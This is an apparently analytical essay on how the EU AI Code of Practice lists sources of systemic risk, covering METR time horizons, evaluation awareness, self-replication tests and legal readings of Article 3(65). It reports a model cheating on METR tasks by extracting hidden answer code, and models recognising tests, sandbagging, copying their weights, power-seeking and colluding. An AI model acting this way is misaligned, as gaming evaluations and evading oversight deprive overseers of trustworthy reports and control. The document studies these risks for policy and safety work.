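In the third draft, identification (Commitment II.3) meant selecting and further characterising the systemic risks "significant enough to warrant further assessment and mitigation". Analysis (Commitment II.4) covered how severe and probable those risks were, and signatories were to consider a model's affordances at that stage. The final Code puts the list of sources in Measure 2.1, which covers identification.

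The order affects what a provider is likely to discover. Suppose tests show that a model colludes with other companies' pricing software when it negotiates for a customer. At the analysis stage, this would help explain a risk the provider had already identified, but at the identification stage it is a reason to ask whether the provider has missed an economic risk. A list of sources is more useful during identification, because a provider that starts only from known risks will tend to find only the causes of those risks.

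One drawback of the move is that, on a literal reading of Measure 2.1, signatories no longer have to consider every listed source for the four specified risks. The December commitment required this in the analysis of all the risks a signatory identified, including cyber offence and weapons.

The AI Office considered moving parts of the taxonomy out of the Code. In a box in the second draft, it pointed out that "systemic risk" is a concept in the Act and must mean the same for every provider, whether or not the provider signs the Code. Some of the considerations for identifying risks, and the lists of risks, might therefore belong in official guidelines. The office did not propose moving the list of sources there. Under Article 56 of the Act, a code of practice is expected to help identify the sources of systemic risks "where appropriate", which gave the office a legal basis for keeping that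 list in the Code.

### What critics wanted, and what they got

The AI Office collected written comments on the first draft through a survey that closed on 28 November 2024, two weeks after publication. Its survey form, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), had a single rating for the whole section on sources, which contained 25 entries. The scale ran from "should be removed in its entirety" to "close to where it needs to be". Respondents had 500 characters (about 80 words) to explain the rating and another 500 to suggest improvements, compared with 2,000 for each such answer on transparency or copyright. They could also upload longer documents.

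The drafters received 354 submissions, but the AI Office kept the survey responses confidential, so outsiders can read only what organisations chose to publish and cannot tell how many respondents objected to a particular source. The drafters also warned in the second draft that they might have left a passage unchanged only because they had not yet got to it, so an entry that stayed in the list from November to December may not have been one that anyone had considered and approved.

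Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, made the broadest criticism. Its *EU AI Act* (2024), published a week before the second draft, objected to assessing risks at the level of the model without regard to context, and argued that this would leave too few resources for risks with better evidence. The complaint about context is weaker when applied to the sources, because the first draft listed 12 factors of configuration and context, including human oversight, the number of users and society's vulnerability. The draft also called for evaluating the model in AI systems like those in which people would foreseeably use it. The complaint is stronger against the list of risks, which was the same for every model.

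In December, the drafters partly addressed the concern about evidence by publishing the considerations they had used to choose the systemic risks. Three of these served as checks on speculation: whether major international frameworks recognised the risk, whether a model provider could meaningfully assess it, and whether existing work had shown that at least some aspects of it could be assessed. But the drafters also invoked the precautionary principle for risks on which the science is incomplete, which supports including risks despite limited evidence. By July, the characteristics that signatories use to identify systemic risks no longer included the three checks.

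None of those checks had applied to the sources. Discriminatory bias and "colluding" with other AI systems have had equal standing on the list since November 2024, although researchers had studied bias in deployed systems for years and had much less evidence of collusion. Treating them equally is easier to defend for sources than for risks, because a signatory only has to consider a source, and considering one that is irrelevant to its model need not take long. Hugging Face's concern about resources still applies later, when a provider decides which of these possibilities to test thoroughly.

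The European technology policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM Europe TPC), a society of computing professionals, raised a narrower objection. The first draft treated the automated use of models for AI research as a systemic risk in its own right. The committee asked the drafters to remove this risk, arguing that faster AI development should not count as harmful to European science.

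They did so in part. In the second draft, automated AI research was no longer a separate risk, but it appeared in the description of loss of human oversight and became a new entry among the capabilities. ACM Europe TPC repeated its request in the next round, still citing the first draft's numbering and its heading "Dangerous model capabilities". The entry stayed. The compromise makes sense, because automated research can speed up work on new medicines as well as produce models that nobody has had time to test. Calling it a capability commits a provider to look at it without assuming the result will be bad.

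Civil society groups were more concerned that the list of risks was too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital rights non-profit, criticised the first draft's entry on "large-scale illegal discrimination". It warned that providers might give low priority to discrimination against smaller minorities. It also called the word "illegal" unnecessarily restrictive, because it is still unclear exactly how anti-discrimination law applies to these models, and because equality bodies have been exploring grounds of discrimination that EU law does not cover, such as socio-economic status and health.

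In December the drafters kept the words "large-scale" and "illegal" in the entry on discrimination, and specified that the discrimination had to result from a model's propensities, excluding intentional misuse. The entry would not have covered a model that an employer deliberately set up to reject applicants from one ethnic group, but it could have covered a model that rejected them because of a bias picked up in training. By July discrimination was no longer among the risks that every signatory must treat as systemic.

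Discriminatory bias remained on the list as a source of systemic risk. The entry had read "bias" until December, and the new wording doesn't require the discrimination to be illegal or large-scale, so it can cover the people CDT was worried about. The final list also includes the new capability concerning fundamental rights, and gives disregard for those rights as an example of misalignment with human values. A provider must consider whether its model is biased, but it has to assess discrimination as a systemic risk only if it concludes that the bias could cause harm on the scale the Act requires.

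## Which capabilities does the Code name, and how far do current models have them?

The table below groups the Code's 14 capabilities by how they could contribute to harm. Samwald and colleagues list them without grouping them, and do not specify what level of each would be worrying.

| Part in causing harm | Capabilities in the Code |
|---|---|
| Tied to one kind of harm | offensive cyber; chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and other weapons; manipulating, persuading or deceiving; infringing fundamental rights |
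| Let a model act for longer or more widely | operating autonomously; learning new tasks; long-horizon planning, forecasting or strategising; processing several modalities; using tools; controlling physical systems |
| Directed at the model itself or its oversight | self-reasoning; evading human oversight; self-replicating, self-improving or modifying its implementation environment; automating AI research and development |

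Cyber, weapons and manipulation capabilities each correspond to a risk that every signatory must assess, so providers have to study them anyway. Capabilities that could infringe fundamental rights do not correspond to any such risk. The Code gives no example of one, but the ability to infer the religion or sexual orientation of millions of people from their ordinary social media posts would be a good example.

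Most of the abilities in the middle row are selling points of current commercial models, which accept images, browse the web and operate other software. They matter because they multiply the effect of more dangerous abilities. For example, a model that can write a convincing fraudulent email is a nuisance, but one that can also find the addresses, send the emails, read the replies and continue for a week unsupervised lets one fraudster do the work of a large gang.

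The abilities in the bottom row matter mainly for loss of control, and the Code's description of that risk mentions most of them. Developers and outside organisations also test whether models could evade human oversight.

Most of the 14 capabilities the Code names have no agreed unit of measurement. Autonomy comes closest, because testers can measure the length of the tasks a model can finish by itself.

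### Operating autonomously

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes AI agents as systems that independently take actions to pursue complex goals with only limited human oversight. The capability to operate autonomously is then the ability to complete such work without human intervention. A person who approves each step of a job can stop a bad step. As models get better at working alone, their users have less reason to check each step, and criminals can delegate more. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents therefore pose a problem for the AI Act, which tacitly assumes that an AI system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment.

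METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, introduced the "time horizon" in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it can complete half the time, where "length" means how long a human expert takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with results for new models, explains the method:

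1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a clear goal, so that a computer can check the result.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
3. It connects the model to a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and manages its interaction with them. It adjusts this set-up on a small group of practice tasks.
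4. It runs the model six times on each of the main tasks, looks for runs in which the model cheated, and rescores them.
5. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs.

The curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. One way to write it is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon (the value of *t* at which it succeeds half the time), and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the probability of success to 0.8 gives (t/h)^β = 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/β). If a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and *β* is 1, its 80% horizon is one hour.

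A time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take a person, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so it doesn't have an even chance at every task as long as its horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which then had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

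METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026 and recalculated the horizons of several older models. The table below combines those values with the Claude Opus 4.6 result from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the two newest values, which come from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
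|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counts cheating | not given |

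METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, lowering recent values by up to 20%, so the January figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are probably a little high.

Between 2019 and 2025, the best models' horizon doubled about every seven months. Counting only models since 2024, it doubled every 89 days on the enlarged set of tasks and every 109 days on the old one. The choice of tasks affects the measured horizon. The January changes raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and cut that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, although the models had not changed.

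### The trouble above 16 hours

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its page on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, so METR has few failures to use when fitting a curve for a very capable model.

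The human times for long tasks are also less reliable. In January, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the rest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives both problems as reasons not to take the 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 literally.

The huge range for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has a different cause. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR didn't consider any of the resulting estimates a reliable measure of what the model can do.

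METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It adds much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are only a rough guide because Faisal is relaying an account in The Information, but they are plausible, since a rise from 12 hours in February to 40 hours in September would mean a doubling about every four months.

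A model that can complete software tasks that take people a working week cannot be assumed to complete week-long tasks in other fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer, and found similar exponential growth in time horizons but very different absolute values. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Even within software, the human completion times METR uses are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who already knows the project.

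### Why task length measures autonomy better than planning

To finish a 12-hour task alone, a model has to keep working, use tools, notice when something goes wrong, and recover, which is close to what autonomy means. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

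The Code has a separate entry for "long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising", but a long task may require little of these. METR's example of a typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. A model can do this by responding well to each error as it appears. Someone else has already chosen the goal, and the model quickly gets feedback on whether each step has worked.

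The original paper acknowledges five ways in which the tasks differ from real work:

- The tasks involve no other agents to work with or compete against.
- Few of them require a model to make efficient use of a limited resource.
- Few of them punish a single mistake.
- The environment rarely changes unless the model acts on it.
- Automatic scoring leaves less room for value judgements.

These conditions make strategy difficult. A company planning a product launch, for example, has rivals, a budget and a limited number of chances to get it right.

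In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites this list to argue that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will transform the economy or endanger people. That goes too far, because cyber-attacks and machine learning experiments are largely software work, and an ability to do 12 hours of it unattended matters for risks that involve them. Witkin's criticism is much stronger against using time horizons to measure planning and strategising. A provider that measures only the time horizon still has to assess that entry in the Code.

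Models have done worse at tasks that call for more strategy. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude identified products that employees wanted, but it sold metal cubes below cost, offered employees steep discounts when they asked, and lost money overall. Improved models did much better in Anthropic's offices a few months later. But the system did badly when staff at the Wall Street Journal tried it in their own building. It ordered live fish, let someone have a PlayStation 5 for free and ended up more than $1,000 in the red. It had to deal with customers who were happy to exploit it, which no task in METR's original set required.

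Those were 2025 models, but newer ones still have trouble with judgement. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees. Neither result is a direct test of long-range strategy, but both suggest that a model can work for a long time without being good at deciding what is worth doing.

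### Self-reasoning and recognising a test

A model capable of self-reasoning might work out what permissions it has and which of its actions its developer records, which would help it get around controls. If it can also recognise a test, it can behave differently during the test. Volkswagen's engineers programmed its diesel cars to do this in emissions tests. A language model wouldn't need such an instruction, because it might have learned in training that text resembling an exam calls for its best behaviour.

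Some tests measure what a model knows about itself. The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024) contains over 13,000 questions in seven categories. Some test whether a model can recognise its own writing, predict its own behaviour, or tell whether a prompt comes from a test or from real use. All 16 models tested did better than chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, was far below the human baseline on some tasks.

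Answering questions is easier than acting on the knowledge. Mary Phuong and colleagues, whose earlier work probably gave the Code the term "self-reasoning", therefore created 11 practical tests in 2025 in which a model must reason about itself and its surroundings to achieve a goal. None of the models they tested showed a level of ability they considered concerning.

Needham and colleagues tested the recognition of evaluations directly in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and others from real use, and asked models how likely each was to come from a test. They scored the answers by the "area under the curve", or AUC:

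AUC = P(the model gives a random test transcript a higher score than a random real one)

Random guessing would score 0.5, and perfect sorting would score 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human baseline was 0.92. Both models and people were better at spotting tests of agents than tests in ordinary chat. This complicates assessments of autonomy, which have to use agents.

The question in this experiment tells the model that it may be in a test, which a model that answers correctly might not otherwise have considered. In September 2025, Anthropic instead counted how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the idea unprompted. The model did so in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated set of behavioural tests. That figure depends heavily on how artificial the test scenarios are, and it excludes cases where the model recognises a test without mentioning it. It also measures something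 different from AUC, so comparing 13% with 0.83 does not show whether models improved between the two studies.

Anthropic's researchers tried to study cases where the model recognised a test without saying so, by suppressing patterns inside the model that seemed to represent the idea of being in a test. In some tests, the model then behaved somewhat worse. This is better evidence than a remark in a transcript because it suggests that recognising the test had affected what the model did.

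By February 2026 the problem was limiting what testers could conclude. Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, but the model commented so often on being tested that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

Good test results can therefore be ambiguous. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was so obvious. According to The Decoder, METR warned that it might be more concerned if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. The Code partly addresses this problem by committing signatories to techniques that minimise the risk of deception during tests, including "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance. A provider would need evidence about evaluation awareness to know how well those techniques had worked.

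### Self-replication

Self-replication means a model gets a working copy of itself running on another computer without human help. A provider can normally stop a dangerous model by switching it off on its own servers, but it can't switch off a copy on hardware that someone else controls. That copy could also make others.

In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench, a set of tests for self-replication. RepliBench divides self-replication into four stages: obtaining resources, copying the model's files out of where they are stored, installing the copy on new hardware, and keeping it running for a long time. It has 86 tasks in 20 families, each covering a component skill, so researchers can measure progress before any model can complete all four stages, and without setting a self-replicating model loose.

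Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families, and in nine when tested only on the hardest versions. The models could rent cloud computers and get past simple security to copy model files. They struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

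These scores count a task as passed if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each has a probability *p* of success, the score is:

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)^10

A model that succeeds 7% of the time would therefore score about 52%. This score is a reasonable way to look for early signs of an ability, but a poor estimate of how often a real attempt would succeed.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the Institute said that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. It stressed that the tests were run in controlled, simplified settings and that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. A real attempt would probably be harder, partly because every stage has to work. A model with a 60% chance at each of four independent stages would complete all four only about 13% of the time. Real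 security teams would also be trying to stop it.

The Institute's judgement about real conditions is now a year old. On METR's software tasks, the best models of 2026 have time horizons several times longer than those of 2025, and much of self-replication is software work. Relying on the 2025 conclusion for a new model without repeating the tests would be risky for a provider. Whether a model can replicate itself also depends on how well the provider protects the model's files.

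### Self-improvement and automated AI research

The Code lists self-improvement and the automation of AI research separately. A model improves itself when it changes its own code or training, and automates research when it does the work of the people who build the next model. Automating research is in practice the more likely way for AI systems to become better at improving AI. The main danger is that new models arrive faster than anyone can test them.

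In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used Claude to rate the work. The index measures the share of work rather than the speed of progress. A model might lead a quarter of the tasks but speed up progress only a little if people are still the bottleneck on the rest.

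*Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often OpenAI's agents succeed at real research tasks. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. According to the Russian press report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. The rise could therefore understate or overstate the improvement in the models.

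A success rate of 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks is much less impressive than a time horizon of a working week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam similarly calculates that agents reach 80% reliability on tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, compared with four hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for unclear or impossible requests and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. Shorter task lengths at the companies are to be expected, because an experienced researcher knows the project and finishes faster than METR's contractors would.

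Cost is another reason for caution. METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from a version that volunteers had already optimised heavily. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that agents were better value than human researchers only up to a certain budget, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model. Of the two best models, GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster.

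Small gains per experiment can add up when a company runs many agents, so METR has also tried to estimate the overall effect at Anthropic. METR (2026) examined Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, with five tasks and ten working days of access; the Code suggests at least 20 for most evaluations. In a longer investigation in November, METR had access to internal information. Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's central estimate as roughly a doubling in the pace of Anthropic's progress since October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Naam cites work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

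Outsiders cannot easily settle that disagreement because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk, including its analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration.

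## What does it mean in law to treat a model's tendencies as a source of risk?

A provider could measure everything its model can do and still not know what the model tends to do. The Code's ten propensities cover these tendencies, but they raise a legal problem that the capabilities do not, because the AI Act's definition of systemic risk mentions capabilities but not tendencies.

### The ten entries

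Samwald and colleagues number the ten propensities but don't group them. The propensities fall fairly naturally into failures of quality, conflicts with people, and behaviour towards other AI systems. The invented examples below all concern a model that buys supplies for a hospital.

| Group | Propensity in the Code | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | "hallucinating", producing misinformation or obscuring sources | It invents a supplier's safety certificate. |
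| Quality | discriminatory bias | It marks down bids from firms whose owners have foreign names. |
| Quality | lack of performance reliability | It orders correctly for weeks, then orders ten times too much. |
| Conflict with people | misalignment with human intent | Told to cut costs, it cancels a maintenance contract that everyone wanted to keep. |
| Conflict with people | misalignment with human values | It reads employees' private messages to look for savings. |
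| Conflict with people | deploying capabilities in harmful ways | It lies to a supplier about a rival's offer. |
| Conflict with people | lawlessness | It skips a public tender that the law requires. |
| Conflict with people | "goal-pursuing", harmful resistance to goal modification, or "power-seeking" | It gives itself authority to approve larger payments. |
| Other AI systems | "colluding" | It helps a supplier's model hide a price rise from the hospital. |
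| Other AI systems | mis-coordination or conflict | It and another hospital's model keep outbidding each other for the same masks. |

The entries overlap. Lying to a supplier is a harmful use of a capability, and it may also be lawless and contrary to what the hospital wanted. The overlap matters little in practice, because a signatory has to consider all ten entries and can record one behaviour under several of them.

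Market pressure is more likely to correct some of these tendencies than others. Customers complain when a model invents certificates, so its provider has a commercial reason to fix the problem. But a customer may be happy with a model that skips a tender or lies to get a better price, since the harm falls on someone else.

### Describing behaviour without assuming a mind

Legal responsibility often depends on what someone meant to do. Fraud, for example, generally requires an intention to deceive. If the Code had followed that approach, a provider could have argued that a language model has no intentions, and an evaluator would have struggled to prove otherwise.

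The Code of Practice puts quotation marks around "hallucinate", "goal-pursuing", "power-seeking" and "colluding", presumably to show that these words are borrowed from descriptions of human behaviour. It gives the marks no legal effect and uses them inconsistently. Its description of the risk of losing control, for example, mentions power-seeking behaviour without quotation marks. A provider would therefore gain little by arguing that its model does not really *seek* power. If the model regularly acquires more access than its tasks need, it shows the pattern the Code describes, whatever the cause.

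The Code's Glossary defines deception by its effect, as "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others", so a model can deceive without meaning to mislead anyone. Glossary definitions extend to grammatical variants, so this one also covers the verb "deceive" in the Code's lists.

The word "systematically" excludes isolated mistakes. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that when Claude ran Anthropic's office vending machine, it proposed to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and red tie. A single claim like this is an error, but a model that regularly told customers a human would bring their order would be deceptive under the Code.

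Taken literally, the definition covers some behaviour that most people would not call deception. A model that confidently gives every patient the same wrong dose of a medicine systematically produces false beliefs, so a hallucination can count as deception. A model that repeatedly tries to mislead its supervisors but never fools them produces no false beliefs, so it falls outside that part of the definition. The drafters partly addressed this by including behaviours "to achieve goals that involve evading oversight", such as underperforming in a test that the model has recognised. But the word "goals" reintroduces some of the language of purpose that the rest of the definition avoids.

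The list defines a lawless model as one that acts "without reasonable regard" to the legal duties that a person in a similar position would have, or to the legally protected interests of the people it affects. Courts are used to judging such regard by conduct, even though the word suggests a state of mind. In negligence cases, they ask what a reasonable person would have done. An evaluator could similarly work out what the law would require of a human purchasing officer, then count how often the model does it.

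Choosing the right person for the comparison is harder. If a model answers a question about chest pain, an evaluator could compare it with a doctor, who has extensive legal duties, or with a well-read friend, who has almost none. National laws also differ across the EU, and the Code doesn't specify which country's law to use. The reference to affected people's legally protected interests helps, because it can apply even when a comparable person's duties are unclear. For example, a model that leaks someone's medical history disregards such an interest whether it is compared with a doctor or a friend.

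### Whose intent, and whose values?

The Code does not specify whose intent counts in the phrase "misalignment with human intent". The company that trained a model, the business that built a product on it, the user and the people affected by the result may all want different things. For example, a model that refuses to tell a user how to make a nerve agent frustrates the user's intent but follows the provider's. Few people would call this refusal a source of systemic risk, since it fits most people's values.

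The final list has separate entries for misalignment with intent and misalignment with values, and neither has priority. The best guide to weighing them is the Code's rule that, in doubtful cases, signatories interpret the appendix in light of the probability and severity of harm. On that approach, a model that follows a poisoner's instructions is a worse problem than one that refuses them. Misalignment with intent matters most where ignoring people's wishes could itself do serious damage, for instance when a model carries on after an operator has told it to stop. The same reasoning explains why the list includes only *harmful* resistance to goal modification, since a model should resist a stranger who tries to talk it out of its safety rules.

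Measure 7.1(4) of the Code requires signatories to specify, in the Model Report they give the AI Office, how they intend the model to operate. This "model specification" sets out the principles the model should follow, how it should prioritise different kinds of principles and instructions, and the topics on which it should refuse. It also includes the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. The priorities are especially useful because they can record whose wishes should prevail when a business customer and a user disagree. Signatories commit to giving their evaluation teams the specification where appropriate, so the teams can compare the model's behaviour with the provider's stated intent.

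A specification is a much weaker basis for judging a model's values. The Code sets no minimum standard for the principles in a specification, so a provider could write permissive ones and report that its model follows them, or rewrite them to match whatever the model does. The Code's example of misalignment with values, "disregard for fundamental rights", limits this freedom because a provider can't rewrite the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The entry on lawlessness also depends on outside law. Beyond rights and law, the provider largely decides which values to test for. Outsiders may be unable to check that choice, because signatories publish only summaries of their Model Reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

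In *Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion*, Palumbo raises constitutional objections to how the AI Act leaves private companies to assess risks to public interests, with the Commission as the only supervisor. His argument concerns systemic risk in general, but it applies especially strongly to an entry on "human values", because people disagree about those far more than about whether a power cut is harmful.

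### Can a tendency cause a risk that is "specific to" capabilities?

Article 3(65) of the AI Act confines systemic risk to risks that are "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Small and old models also hallucinate and discriminate. A provider could therefore argue that these tendencies can't be sources of systemic risk, and that the Code goes further than the Act by listing them.

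The strength of that argument depends on what "specific to" means. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, consider three possibilities:

- The *type* of risk must exist only in the most advanced models. This would exclude a great deal, because older models can also assist with cyber-attacks or disinformation to some degree.
- The *level* of risk, meaning the probability of harm combined with its severity, must be significantly higher in the most advanced models.
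- The risk must come from an ability that the most advanced models have, even if other models share it. Producing text would be enough, so hallucination and large-scale discrimination could qualify.

They would prefer a more open definition but conclude that the test based on the level of risk prevails. That test fits the Act's definition of risk and Recital 110, which describes systemic risks as increasing with model capabilities. An ability as ordinary as producing text, by contrast, is hard to reconcile with Article 51, which links high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and computing power.

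The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code also supported a narrow interpretation. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they called specificity to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the definition and urged the Commission to make clear that the obligations apply only to risks that meet this condition. Under Recital 111, which the Future of Life Institute also reproduces, benchmarks for high-impact capabilities should be "strong predictors" of systemic risk. That expectation would make little sense if tendencies mattered as much as capabilities.

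This argument strongly supports the view that a bad tendency is not a systemic risk by itself, but it gives little reason to think that a tendency can't be a *source* of such a risk. Article 3(65) limits which risks count as systemic, but it doesn't limit what may cause them. Similarly, if a forest burns only in dry summers, the risk of fire is specific to those summers, but careless smokers who drop cigarettes all year are still a source of it.

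The best support for this view is Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers to assess sources of risk that may lie in a model's use as well as its development. How people use a model is not one of its capabilities, so capabilities can't be the only sources. The provision is binding and easy to reconcile with Article 3(65), but it doesn't mention propensities and can't make an ordinary risk systemic.

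Recital 110 comes closer to mentioning a model's tendencies, since it has counterparts to the Code's entries on intent, reliability and bias. But *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing systemic risks from advanced AI, describes the Act's recitals as "nonbinding but clarifying". Recital 110 can therefore help a court choose between plausible interpretations of Article 3(65), but it can't override the article.

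A tendency shared by many models can create a risk specific to the most capable ones. Suppose an older model and a newer one each take an unauthorised shortcut in one task out of 1,000. The older model can only edit documents, and a bad shortcut costs €1,000 to fix. The newer one is capable enough to manage a hospital's computer network, where a bad shortcut could do €10 million of damage.

expected harm per task = probability × severity

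older model: 0.001 × €1,000 = €1

newer model: 0.001 × €10,000,000 = €10,000

Both models have the same tendency, but the expected harm is 10,000 times greater in the newer one. A risk like this would easily pass the test that Hacker and colleagues favour, although it would still have to meet the Act's other conditions.

*Bench-2-CoP* (2025), a study of whether existing benchmarks cover what the Code requires, uses similar reasoning. The Code does not match its four named risks to particular capabilities and propensities, so a team of experts did the matching. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, they treated a model's knowledge of these fields as the main component. They considered this knowledge a risk when combined with a tendency to use capabilities destructively and a disregard for legal or ethical limits. Their mapping is expert judgement rather than evidence about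 real models, and it understates the danger of misuse, since a malicious person can supply the destructive purpose. But it fits the Code's definition of a source, which covers factors that might give rise to systemic risk alone or in combination with others.

The argument is strongest for tendencies that bring a model into conflict with people. A very capable model that resists being shut down might succeed, while a weak one would only be a nuisance. Accordingly, the Code lists misalignment, deception, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking among the possible origins of loss of control.

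This reasoning works less well for failures of quality, such as hallucination. On Hacker and colleagues' interpretation, if the risk from hallucination is about the same in advanced and older models, it isn't systemic, however high it is. It could still qualify where greater capability increases the potential harm, for example if an agent invents a fact and then bases a week of unsupervised work on it. Collusion is somewhere in between, because fairly simple pricing software may be able to keep prices high, but a more capable model could do so in more markets and hide it better.

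Bias is also hard to classify as a systemic risk because such a risk must have a significant impact on the EU market. Hacker and colleagues point out that discrimination may affect markets only indirectly, but they argue that harm to fundamental rights should count because those rights are part of the market's legal structure. The definition of systemic risk mentions negative effects on fundamental rights, which gives their argument some support, though they concede that the wording is not conclusive.

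They also think that tying systemic risk to the most advanced models was a mistake. Less advanced image models have produced fake nudes of real people, for example. A model may also stop counting as a source of systemic risk when better ones appear, even if its behaviour and use stay the same. This is a good reason to amend the Act, but it doesn't change what Article 3(65) currently means.

Other scholars emphasise the law's uncertainty. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act makes systemic risk a "flexible yet uncertain legal category". In a paper summarised in Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, Theodoros Karathanasis considers whether providers might exploit the ambiguity, including possible confusion about the source of a risk.

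The most convincing interpretation of Article 3(65) of the AI Act is that a model's tendency can be a source of systemic risk, but only where a high-impact capability makes the resulting harm much more likely or more severe. Christoph Winter, general editor of the *Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law*, says that many of the most consequential provisions in this part of the Act "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation" (Institute for Law & AI, *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law*, 2026). The Court of Justice of the European Union would have the final say on Article 3(65).

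### What this means for providers

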